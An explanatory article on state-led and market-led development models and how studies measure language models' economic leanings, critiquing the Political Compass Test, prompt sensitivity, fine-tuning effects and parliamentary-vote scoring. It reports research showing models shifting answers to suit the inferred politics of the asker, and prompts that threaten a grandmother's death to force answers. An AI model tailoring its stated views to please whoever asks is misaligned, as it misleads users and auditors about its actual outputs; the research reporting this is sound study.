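# How Language Models Portray State-Led and Market-Led Economic Development, and How This Is Measured

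## What are the rival development models, and how can a language model portray them?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers to questions asked in ordinary language. Companies in the United States, China and Europe build the best-known models. Students, officials and journalists now ask them questions that economists have debated since the 1950s, such as how poor countries grow rich, how far the state should direct industry, and whether foreign aid helps.

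A development model is a country's strategy for economic growth. In state-led development, a government directs credit, investment or trade toward industries it chooses. Market-led development relies on private allocation of resources, open trade and limited government intervention. No country has followed either in pure form, and advocates of each often credit their own model for the same success. Judging which side a language model's answers favour therefore requires some knowledge of the economics.

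### State-led development

The case for the state rests mostly on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the decades after the Second World War. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson coined the phrase "developmental state" in a 1982 study of Japan, and other scholars applied it to Japan's neighbours. *The Developmental State* (Wade, 2018) describes how such states worked, from the perspective of a defender of the idea.

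These countries began poor, with few natural resources and little capital. Their governments held down wages and luxury spending so that more of the national income could go into investment. State-owned banks lent to industries the planners wanted, such as steel, shipbuilding and electronics, and capital controls kept the money in the country. Tariffs shielded the new producers in the domestic market, while exporters could import their inputs tariff-free so that their prices stayed competitive abroad. By Wade's figures, investment in Taiwan rose from 14 per cent of GDP in 1954 to about 40 per cent in 1974. In South Korea it rose from 10 per cent in 1960 to 36 per cent in the late 1970s.

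Many governments have provided cheap credit and tariffs without their countries getting rich. On this account, the East Asian governments differed by attaching conditions to their help. A protected firm had to close the gap in price and quality with the imports it replaced. Once it had nearly done so, or had plainly failed, the state withdrew the help and used it elsewhere. India protected its car industry without such conditions, and Wade points out that the industry kept building a limousine with 1950s British technology until foreign firms arrived in the 1980s. The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990) made the same argument a generation earlier, contrasting subsidies in exchange for performance with the "free-for-all" in less successful countries from Latin America to Eastern Europe.

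China later took a related path. From 1978 the Communist Party let farm households sell part of their crop, opened coastal zones to foreign investors and freed most prices in stages, while keeping the big banks and much of heavy industry under state ownership. By 2010 the economy had grown by more than 6 per cent a year for 33 years running, breaking Taiwan's record of 32. One camp attributes this growth to the markets China opened, and the other to the state's continued control of credit.

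### Market-led development

The market side has a founding document, though its author came to regret what others made of it. Williamson (1990), in *What Washington Means by Policy Reform*, asked which reforms official Washington (the US government, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) could agree on for the indebted countries of Latin America. He arrived at ten, and called the result the Washington Consensus:

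- fiscal discipline
- public spending moved toward primary health care, primary education and infrastructure
- lower marginal tax rates on a broader base
- interest rates set by the market
- a competitive exchange rate
- freer trade
- openness to foreign direct investment
- privatisation
- deregulation, in the sense of removing barriers to entry and exit
- secure property rights

Williamson's list is milder than its reputation suggests. On trade, he accepted that infant industries (new ones not yet able to compete with foreign firms) might merit "substantial but strictly temporary protection", and that a general tariff of 10 to 20 per cent might be acceptable as a way to diversify industry.

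A decade later, Williamson (2000) complained in *What Should the World Bank Think about the Washington Consensus?* that people now used the phrase to mean "market fundamentalism", the belief that markets can handle everything. He had never held that belief, and he had deliberately left full freedom of capital movements off his list of reforms. He also conceded that parts of East Asia had departed from his advice on trade and deregulation, and that South Korea had turned away most foreign direct investment. So when a model writes "the Washington Consensus failed", the claim could be about Williamson's ten reforms or about laissez-faire.

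In many poor countries, the reforms came with structural adjustment loans, which the World Bank and the IMF made on condition that the government change its economic policies. Wade reports that the Bank's adjustment loans of the 1980s carried more conditions on trade liberalisation than on anything else. These conditions do not prove that the lenders forced the change. Irwin (2022), in *The World Bank, the IMF, and the GATT/WTO*, describes the trade opening of the 1980s and 1990s as largely unilateral, with support from the international institutions, and Williamson also preferred to describe the change as intellectual convergence. The same events are described both as "imposed by Washington" and as "adopted by reformers", so a language model's choice between these phrases is a small part of how it portrays the reforms.

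Economists on the market side also dispute that state direction explains East Asia's growth. In *The East Asian Miracle* (1993), the World Bank credited that growth to low inflation, schooling, sound finance and above all openness to trade, and judged that promoting particular industries had generally not worked. Japan's finance ministry had pressed for the study and contributed 1.2 million dollars to it after Bank officials criticised Japan's subsidised lending in Southeast Asia. The ministry believed that such lending had produced Japan's own economic miracle. Wade draws the opposite conclusion from the same record, but grants that neither side has produced decisive evidence. The Bank has since changed its position. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, wrote in the foreword to Fernandes and Reed (2026), *Industrial Policy for Development*, that the 1993 advice "has not aged well".

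### The "Beijing Consensus" and some terms that travel with it

Joshua Cooper Ramo popularised the name "Beijing Consensus" in a 2004 paper for a British think tank, the Foreign Policy Centre. Unlike the Washington Consensus, it has no agreed list of ten policies. The historian Arif Dirlik, in an essay for Globalization and Autonomy, a Canadian research project, argued that the term appeals because it gives opponents of Washington a rallying point, not because it describes a coherent economic position. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, from Harvard's Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies, points out that Meiji-era Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore all show features of what people now call the "China Model", and the political scientist Scott Kennedy has dismissed the whole notion as a myth. A test that asks a language model whether it prefers the Washington or the Beijing Consensus therefore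 compares a specific list of policies with a term that has no agreed content.

Industrial policy is easier to define. It is government action meant to change which industries an economy has. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, add that it always involves choosing, "We promote X but not Y", even when nobody mentions the Y. Subsidies and tariffs are the familiar tools, but training programmes, land and regular meetings between officials and firms also count. The overview of the World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* extends the term beyond manufacturing to farming, tourism and professional services. A review of national plans from 183 economies found that all of them target at least one industry. Which economies use industrial policy most depends on the measure. Juhász and colleagues conclude that advanced economies appear to use it more, while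 the Bank says developing economies do, based on tariffs, subsidies as a share of GDP and the number of industries in national plans.

Foreign aid is money, goods or expertise that one government gives another for development or relief, including loans on terms much softer than the market's. Development lending is wider. It takes in loans at or near market rates from the World Bank, the regional development banks and national lenders such as the Export-Import Bank of China. The Belt and Road Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in 2013, is a programme under which mostly state-owned Chinese banks finance, and Chinese firms often build, railways, ports and power stations abroad. Most of that money is lent, not given. To call all of it "Chinese aid" is generous, and to call all of it "debt" leaves out the grants. (Whether aid of any kind raises growth is a dispute of its own.)

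### Not left against right, and not China against America

Two other quarrels lie close to the one between state and market, and tests of models often measure one of them in its place.

The debate between state-led and market-led development is close to the one between left and right, but the two don't always line up. Williamson observed that in much of the world, a person's attitude to public ownership was long the litmus test of which side they were on. That test fails badly in South Korea. General Park Chung Hee took power in a coup in May 1961, and his junta at once pledged to fortify the anti-communist system, strengthen ties with the United States and build a self-reliant economy. Lee (2021), in *The 1960s in South Korea*, calls his rule an "anti-communist developmental dictatorship". Park set up an Economic Planning Board and, according to *Park, Chung Hee 1917*, a biography in the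 University of Maryland's digital archive, gave large conglomerates preferential loans to manufacture for export. In 1972 he suspended the constitution, made himself president for life and pushed the economy into heavy industry while he punished dissent. His government directed the economy, but it was hostile to organised labour and far from the left. Yet South Korea, Taiwan and Japan also carried out land reforms that expropriated landlords, a policy that most questionnaires would score as left-wing.

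Right-wing leaders have also intervened in industry. Juhász and colleagues note that Ronald Reagan protected American steel, cars and motorcycles from imports, that Margaret Thatcher offered Japanese car makers financial incentives to invest in Britain, and that Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator and free-market icon, subsidised forestry. A score for "economic left" or "economic right" combines taxes, welfare and unions with the question of who steers investment, and only that question divides the development models.

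China and the United States are also a poor example of the contrast between state-led and market-led development. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) compares China, the European Union and the United States from 2009 to 2024 using Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that affect trade and investment. Subsidies were the dominant tool in all three. The yearly number of measures that favour domestic firms over foreign ones was about 1,100 until 2019 and close to 1,900 in 2022–2024. The American measures include the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor plants, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy.

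The United States raised tariffs in 2025 to their highest level in a century. But Rickard (2025) argues in *Tariffs versus Subsidies* that these tariffs were not part of a planned industrial strategy, because the same administration wanted to roll back subsidies to business.

The Cold War further complicates the contrast between the models. Taiwan, one of the great successes of state-led development, drew partly on American money and advice. By Wade's account, American aid to Taiwan averaged about 600 million dollars a year from 1951 to 1965 (in 2016 dollars), then the most per head anywhere, and American officials there backed the faction that wanted strong state leadership of a mostly private economy.

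If a language model's answers favor Washington in a dispute over chips, that does not show that they favor free markets, because Washington's position in that dispute is itself interventionist. Findings about how language models treat the two governments are evidence about loyalty or national framing. They are evidence about development models only where the question also covers who should direct the economy.

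### How a model arrives at an answer

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts well, over trillions of words of text, which fragment of text comes next. The material about Korea or the IMF in that text, and the proportions in which it appears, shape the predictions. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, and usually on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, so that it replies to questions instead of continuing them. The user then supplies a prompt, often preceded by hidden instructions from the company that runs the service. The model gives every possible next fragment a score *z*, and the software draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), adds it to the text and repeats. Raising the temperature *T* makes lower-scoring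 fragments more likely, while near zero the software almost always picks the top-scoring one. Many current models also write out reasoning or search the web before they reply.

Because a model's answers are drawn at random, one answer is weak evidence. Suppose a model agrees with "governments should protect new industries" in 60 per cent of draws. A researcher who asks once has a 40 per cent chance of recording the minority reply, while asking a hundred times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Repeating the question reduces this random error but does not show whether the wording affects the answer. The model might agree only 45 per cent of the time that "governments should shield new industries from foreign competition", and a researcher would have to ask that version too to find out.

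A stance is the position a single answer expresses for or against something. A lean is a model's consistent tendency to favor one side across many prompts. Most public arguments about biased models rest on a screenshot, which can show only a stance.

### Five things a study can measure

Even a carefully established lean is established only for a particular kind of output. For example, researchers can put the question "Should Ethiopia protect its textile industry?" to a model in at least five ways.

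| What the study measures | How it puts the question | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| The stance the model picks | "Ethiopia should protect its textile industry." Agree or disagree? | The option chosen |
| The stance of the text it writes | Write a short article on whether Ethiopia should protect its textile industry. | Which side the article favours, as judged by a grader |
| What it leaves out | The same request for an article | Which arguments and facts on a checklist never appear |
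| What it recommends | Advise Ethiopia's trade minister, who has a fixed budget. | The policy, its size and its duration |
| What effects it predicts | If Ethiopia raises its tariff on imported cloth, what happens to jobs, prices and exports? | The predicted direction of each change, set against the evidence |

A forced-choice test, in which a model must pick one of a few given answers, leaves no room for conditions, and on this question most of the economics concerns conditions. Williamson, who made an exception for infant industries, could honestly have ticked either box. So a model that ticks "disagree" nearly every time may look market-led without favoring that approach.

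If asked for an article, the same model might write more favourably about protection, with a long passage on how South Korea industrialised and a short one on the costs of protection. This would not necessarily indicate a fault in the model, because articles about industrialisation tend to focus on the countries that industrialised, and a model trained on them will tend to write similar ones. This is an open-ended test, in which the model writes freely and someone grades the text afterwards, so the result also depends on the grader's idea of a neutral article.

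The article could be even in tone and still mislead by omission. It might cite Korean tariffs without the performance conditions attached to them. It might omit that a tariff on imported cloth raises costs for Ethiopian garment exporters unless the state refunds the duty, as the East Asian governments did. It might also leave out that Ethiopia lost duty-free access to the American market at the start of 2022, which hurt those exporters regardless of Ethiopia's import policy. A grader who scores only tone will miss all three omissions. Catching them takes a checklist, and its author has to decide in advance what a fair answer must contain.

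A language model's policy recommendation can differ from the stance it picks without contradicting it. Fernandes and Reed match policy tools to the size of a country's market, the capacity of its government and the room in its budget. In their scheme, import tariffs require resources and a large local market. Whether Ethiopia has such a market is arguable, because it has well over a hundred million people but most of them have little to spend. Industrial parks are feasible almost anywhere. A language model that followed this reasoning would recommend that the minister build a park for textile firms, with training attached, instead of imposing a tariff. That advice rejects protection but supports industrial policy, so a study that equates "against tariffs" with "market-led" would wrongly classify it as market-led.

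Predictions differ again, because someone can expect an effect without wanting it. A committed free-trader may well predict that a tariff on cloth will raise employment in Ethiopian textile mills, and object to that effect because the workers and money would come from somewhere more productive. Juhász and colleagues similarly distinguish a policy's effectiveness (whether it moved investment into steel, for example) from its success (whether steel was where the market was failing). A prediction is therefore evidence of a lean only on a contested item, a cause-and-effect question to which supporters of markets and supporters of intervention expect different answers. A question about jobs in the protected mills will seldom qualify, but one about Ethiopia's total exports ten years later might.

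*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) belongs to this last line of work. This approach is useful because predictions, unlike opinions, can turn out to be wrong. Where the evidence gives a clear answer, a model that leans toward the state or the market would make more mistakes in that direction. Researchers can therefore detect a lean without first deciding what the model ought to believe about the state.

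## Can a political compass test show where a model stands between state and market?

The Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire that dates from 2001, is the instrument researchers use most often to give a model a political position. It produces two scores, one of which places the model on an economic scale from left to right. The economic score shows, with a good deal of noise, that most models pick answers a European or American reader would call left of centre, but it cannot show whether a model prefers state-led or market-led development.

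### From 62 answers to two numbers

The test has 62 one-sentence statements. Fourteen are on a page about the economy, and the rest cover the nation and the world, personal values, society, religion and sex. Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A formula assigns each answer an unpublished weight and adds up the weights to give an economic coordinate, from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a social coordinate, from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

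To test a model, researchers send it a statement, the four options and usually an instruction to choose one. They then enter the answers on the website or into a copy of its formula. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the official translations of the test, sends each statement in a separate request with no record of earlier ones, so that one answer cannot influence the next.

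Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made such a copy in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They filled in the test at random 372 times and recorded the coordinates the website returned for each set of answers. Since the website only adds up weights, they could use a linear regression on 322 of the sets to work out how much each answer was worth relative to the others. On the other 50 sets, the recovered formula missed the true coordinates by about 0.003 points, on a scale 20 points wide.

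In the recovered formula, 18 statements affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. The remaining statement, that a genuine free market needs limits on the power of multinationals to create monopolies, affects neither score. Debevc and colleagues checked this by hand on the website and found that the coordinates stayed the same whichever answer they chose.

Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social coordinate by 0.47 for a social one. The difference arises because 18 economic statements and 43 social statements each cover a scale about 20 points wide. As a result, a few answers decide the economic score. Under the reconstructed weights, random answers would give economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 1.2 for social scores.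 A single economic score of −1.5 is therefore well within the range that random answers produce.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is presented, has a limited effect on economic scores. Agreement counts as left on nine of the 18 economic statements and as right on the other nine, which is a rough form of balanced keying. A respondent who strongly disagreed with all 62 statements on the test would score 0.0 on the economic axis.

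### What models usually score

Debevc and colleagues used their formula on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3. They asked the questions in 14 languages. For each model, they drew 300 combinations of language, wording, instructions, answer labels and order of options, and repeated this at three levels of numerical precision. They read off the probability that the model gave to each of the four answers instead of having it write one, which removes the randomness of sampling a single answer.

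The larger models mostly came out left of centre and libertarian. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma, for example, averaged −2.73 on the economic axis. The largest Gemma favoured the left-scoring side on 71 per cent of the economic statements, or about 13 of 18, compared with the nine expected from a model that ignored the content. The largest Qwen reached 67 per cent. The smallest Gemma scored exactly at chance and landed near the centre of the chart. Debevc and colleagues warn against calling that centrism, because the model answered without regard to what the statements said.

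Prompt language typically moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The size of the shift did not simply depend on how widely a language is spoken, since Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift a score as much as French or German. In some comparisons, the way of asking had a larger effect. When the Qwen models reasoned in English before choosing, their economic scores were 1.91 points further left than when the researchers read the probabilities directly, though only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two procedures.

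Other recent work also finds that models lean left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which 96.3 per cent of models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave the 62 statements to six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and all six leaned left. But their score averages economic and social statements together, so it is a weaker measure of economic views than the website's own coordinate.

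The older results vary more than their reputation suggests. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 12 papers that had given models the test by February 2024. All 12 had tested some version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and most reported economic scores for it between −3 and −7. But the review also lists three very different results for what it records as one version, text-davinci-003. A researcher who made the model choose among the test's four answers got about −5. A team that let it respond freely, then classified each response as agreement or disagreement, got about 0. Another team translated the statements into Bangla and got +2, on the right.

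Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) doubted the compass enough to build another measure, grounded in political science theory. They found that models lean *Only a Little to the Left*, as their title puts it, which is a milder result than the scores of −5 or −7 in the early papers.

### Where a Korean planner would land

Even if the economic score were perfectly stable, it does not appear to measure a model's view of state-led and market-led development. None of the test's 62 statements mentions state banks, directed credit, subsidies to industry, five-year plans or foreign aid, and only one is plainly about trade policy. The rest of the economic content concerns taxes, welfare, health care, corporate conduct, the arts and the morality of getting rich. *Language Non-Invariance* describes the 18 economic items as covering markets, redistribution and the role of the state, and the formula reduces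 all three to one number.

To illustrate the problem, the table lists six of the test's statements, in shortened form, with guesses at how three hypothetical people would answer: an official in Park Chung Hee's Economic Planning Board around 1972, a Chinese economic official today, and a Scandinavian social democrat. The second column shows which side agreement favours, according to Törnberg and Schimmel, who coded all the statements by hand.

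| Statement | Agreement counts as | Korean planner | Chinese official | Scandinavian social democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade | ambiguous | agree | agree | probably disagree |
| The freer the market, the freer the people | right | disagree (left) | disagree (left) | disagree (left) |
| What is good for the most successful corporations is good for everyone | right | agree (right) | disagree (left) | disagree (left) |
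| Land should not be bought and sold | left | disagree (right) | agree (left) | disagree (right) |
| People who can pay should have access to better medical care | right | agree (right) | agree (right) | disagree (left) |
| People who can work but refuse to should not expect support | right | agree (right) | agree (right) | agree (right) |

The test places the planner on the right, with four right-wing answers and one left-wing answer. He directs the country's credit, but to private conglomerates, so he has good reason to say that what is good for them is good for Korea. His government inherited a land reform that had turned tenants into owners. It did not introduce compulsory health insurance until 1977, and at first the insurance covered only employees of large firms.

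The Chinese official comes out slightly left, by three answers to two. In China, all land belongs to the state or to village collectives, and users can buy and sell only the right to use it. The Party has also disciplined some of the country's most successful corporations. But Chinese hospitals sell better care to those who pay, and Xi Jinping warned in 2021 against welfare that supports the idle.

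The social democrat does too, with the same count. But the social democrat would leave most investment to private firms and banks, tax the proceeds heavily, and keep the borders open to trade, which small exporting countries depend on. That position is closer to market-led development than anything the other two would accept on who should direct the economy. The social democrat agrees with the last statement because Scandinavian welfare systems also expect the unemployed to look for work.

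These answers are informed guesses, and someone who knows the countries well may want to change one. Two of the planner's answers would have to change to put him on the left. The statement most relevant to industrial strategy also separates the camps badly, because even Williamson, who made an exception for infant industries, could have agreed with it. Törnberg and Schimmel marked that statement as ambiguous, but the website's formula has no such category and gives every statement except the one about monopolies a weight on one axis or the other.

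Törnberg and Schimmel place one argument for state-led development on the social axis rather than the economic one. The statement says that a one-party state has the advantage of avoiding the arguments that delay progress, and agreeing with it counts as authoritarian. The planner and the Chinese official would probably agree with it as a claim about economic growth. A model could reject it for reasons unrelated to the state's role in the economy.

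One might try to get around this by asking a model to answer as an authoritarian planner. Debevc and colleagues did something similar by assigning political roles to their models. This worked well on the economic axis, where the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored +6.94 as a believer in laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. The exception was the authoritarian-left role. Excluding the smallest Gemma, models in that role gave left-scoring answers to about three quarters of the economic statements, but authoritarian answers to only 48 per cent of the social ones, slightly below chance. The largest Gemma, for instance, rejected the statement on racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity, as a real member of a ruling communist party might well do. Debevc and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including gaps in the training data, the effects of safety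 training, and the compass combining "authoritarian" and "left" in a way that models do not.

*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) defines its economic axis more directly, as the degree to which a political actor favours "market mechanisms (positive) vs. state allocation (negative)". On that axis, the Korean planner and the Chinese official would both fall on the state side, and the social democrat would be closer to the market. The paper uses models to rate politicians and parties in regions where data are scarce, but a researcher could use the same definition to score what a model writes.

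### What happens when models don't have to choose

Ten of the 12 papers in the 2024 review used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues instead gave ten models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all 62 statements and the four options without telling them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most valid answers, responding validly to 75.8 per cent of the statements.

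Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers and found only six refusals. In 95 the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, but in 63 it went on to give arguments for both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side. The political compass test has no option for an answer that argues both sides.

The researchers then tried prompts that pressed the models harder to answer with a label. The mildest read "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 complied at least 80.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama models stopped complying once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Comparing scores across models therefore partly means comparing how readily they comply with such prompts.

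Small changes in the prompt's wording also shifted the scores. Mistral 7B scored −3.6 on the economic axis when asked for its "perspective" on the statements and −6.0 when asked how it "perceived" them. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 when asked how it perceived the statements and −3.2 when told to "state your opinion". Each model's two most distant positions on the chart were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in the website's 2020 placements. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14.

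In a final experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral were told to take a clear side on the same statements in opinion pieces, blog posts and answers to reporters. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it had to pick an option but mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The models seem to have a tendency to agree with statements in the multiple-choice version, though they could also have a tendency to disagree in essays. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the answer from left to right. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, the models had mostly stopped agreeing with left-wing statements, so at least part of the left lean in the multiple-choice scores came from the format.

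All of these models are old now, and Röttger and colleagues thought that later ones might answer more consistently. To some extent they do. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models questions from a public opinion survey four times in identical words, most models gave the same answer each time to most questions. But Debevc and colleagues still found that the wording of instructions clearly affected almost every model they tested in 2026.

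### Retraining on neutral text

Researchers and companies often fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text so that it does some task better. If the compass measured political convictions, fine-tuning on political text should change the score more than fine-tuning on neutral text. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*.

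The researchers used four small open-weight models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3). They fine-tuned each model separately on eight datasets, one politically charged and one neutral for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. This produced nine versions of each model, including the original. They gave each version the political compass test with ten prompt wordings and eight combinations of technical settings, such as temperature. This should have made 2,880 tests, but some versions could not answer every statement, which left 2,693 complete tests.

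The technical settings hardly mattered. The wording of the prompt affected the economic scores of all four models, and fine-tuning affected those of three. Kamal and colleagues found no difference between fine-tuning on neutral text and on political text. Each produced a significant shift in economic scores in 11 of 16 pairings of model and task. They repeated the analysis with 8 Values, a similar questionnaire with four axes, and reached the same conclusion.

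They argue that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so a score that changes when a model trains on such material is a doubtful measure of politics. They did not test this claim about people. Some of the shifts could also have a simpler cause. Fine-tuning can change how a model handles multiple-choice instructions, and Röttger and colleagues showed that the handling of instructions is enough to move the score. Either way, a company that fine-tunes a model to summarise trade reports may change the model's economic score without teaching it anything about trade policy.

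### Answers that follow the asker

Survey researchers have studied for decades how people adjust their answers to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel looked for the same effect in models. In April 2026 they put three sets of questions to their six models: the 62 compass statements, 25 items from a political typology, and 1,540 items from opinion surveys, the last two sets both from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They knew how Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans had answered the survey items between 2017 and 2021, so they could calculate which group a model's answers resembled more.

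All six models leaned left on all three sets of questions when there was no introduction. The researchers then repeated the compass, the typology and the 500 most partisan survey items with one sentence added in front, keeping the questions and answer options the same. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and another replaced the label with "progressive Democrat". The experiment produced 30,990 responses in total.

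| Introduction | Survey items on which the model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel scored answers on the compass from −2 (left) to +2 (right). When the asker was a conservative Republican, GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 to +0.47, and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Five of the six models crossed the midpoint, while GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. When the asker was a university researcher auditing AI, the answers to the survey items barely changed from those given without an introduction.

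The models' answers also shifted about eight times as far to the right for a Republican asker as they did to the left for a Democratic one. The researchers measured each shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution of answers into another, multiplied by how far they would have to move along the scale.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the difference to who a model infers is asking a bare multiple-choice question. When told to pick the answer the asker wanted to hear, models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time if the asker had no introduction, 87 per cent if the asker was progressive and 19 per cent if the asker was conservative. When models described the likely asker in their own words, 94 per cent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. On this account, part of the left lean in ordinary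 tests arises because models adjust their answers to suit an asker they infer is an academic.

The experiment leaves little doubt that one sentence about the asker can reverse a model's apparent politics, but there is weaker evidence that the ordinary score also comes from adapting to an imagined asker. When models rated that imagined asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student with civics homework. None of these should prompt answers suited to a professor, yet the results changed little. The researchers rely on a correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model began and how far right it moved. But they measured the movement from that same starting point, so models that began further left would have moved further even if all six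 had ended up at the same score. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can also be read as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would, and they accept that this probably explains some of the shift.

A much larger experiment also suggests that scores move easily. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the political compass test in the role of 200,000 invented people. Adding a right-authoritarian label to the description moved every model's scores in the intended direction. A left-libertarian label did the same for the largest models, but it pushed the economic scores of three of the four smallest to the right.

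The cues in these experiments are a poor guide to where a model stands between state and market. Törnberg and Schimmel use American party labels, and the Republicans of 2026 support high tariffs. A model that accommodates a Republican asker might shift toward both low taxes and import duties. A separate question, and a more useful one for development, is how the model would answer someone who introduced herself as an adviser to Ethiopia's trade ministry.

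### Do several weak instruments make a strong one?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) defends the usual finding that models lean left. It concedes that many of the studies have poor methods, especially those that give models questionnaires, but argues that so many papers reporting the same lean are convincing evidence that it exists. Törnberg and Schimmel's own starting results support this argument, since three sets of questions put all six models on the left. Results from voting-advice questionnaires, which match voters to parties, also support it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a 2026 study in which models agreed with left-wing parties on more than 75 per cent of the items in the German questionnaire.

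Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when their methods don't share the same flaws. Most of these tests offer a fixed set of answers, and a model can recognise each as a survey. If the format pushes answers to the left, it will do so in every study that uses it, and adding more such studies won't correct the error.

In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) avoided the problem by not asking the models any questions. They measured how well ten models predicted the manifestos and parliamentary speeches of real parties in 37 languages, based on the probability each model gave to each next fragment of text. They then ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, giving four points to the most predictable family and none to the least, so each family would average 2.0 if a model treated them all equally. Social democrats scored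 between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, while nationalists and the radical right scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Those figures only partly fit a left-of-centre lean. Conservatives came second in nearly every model, with scores of 2.4 to 3.1, while parties to the left of the social democrats scored about 2 or less. Liberal parties, which are often the most market-friendly in Europe, scored between 1.5 and 2.0. The scores seem to reflect familiarity with large governing parties more than position on the left-right scale. Predictability also doesn't establish agreement, since a speech full of stock phrases can be easy for a model to predict.

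Evidence that the lean depends on the instrument also complicates the reply. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gave models both an abstract questionnaire and concrete policy decisions from one country with four national languages. As its title indicates, the models' answers were progressive on the questionnaire but centrist on the policy decisions. This difference matters a lot for economic development, because ministers often have to decide whether to extend a tariff but seldom whether freer markets make freer people.

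The defenders are probably right that models' answers to the usual questions lean somewhat to the left, but this does not imply support for state-led development. The typology, the voting-advice questionnaires and the compass all sort people by the party politics of rich democracies, and the Korean planner would be equally hard to place on all of them.

### Scoring models on parliamentary votes

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used motions from real parliaments instead of a questionnaire. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with each party's votes. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action. Then they told nine models to vote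 for or against the motions, with the option to abstain on the Spanish ones.

The method replaces the compass's hidden weights with a scale that anyone can inspect. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate European parties on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and on a cultural scale. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, and checked it by leaving out one party at a time. The votes accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings. The researchers then entered the language models' votes into the same regression, treating each model as a party.

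The models landed in the centre or slightly to its left. In the Netherlands their economic scores were roughly between 4 and 6, around the middle of the scale. They scored somewhat further left in Norway and further right in Spain. In all three countries they voted most often with left-wing parties and least often with the far right. Rewording the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes, but the overall placement held, unlike the placements of GPT-3.5 and Mistral on the political compass test.

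Most models supported the same motion less often when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party. Both this result and the basic placement come from models that were old or small by 2026, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2.

Voting is still a forced choice, and motions cannot easily be reversed the way questionnaire items can. A model that tends to vote "for" will resemble whichever parties support the most motions, which may be opposition parties with little to lose. Chen and colleagues used every motion from their period, which keeps them from choosing convenient ones, but their score also combines votes on farm rules, hospital waiting lists and asylum.

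The expert survey's economic scale combines redistribution with the role of the state, much like the compass. In Norway, governments of both left and right have kept the state as majority owner of Equinor, the national oil company. Where parties agree like this, researchers cannot use their votes to measure a model's position on state ownership.

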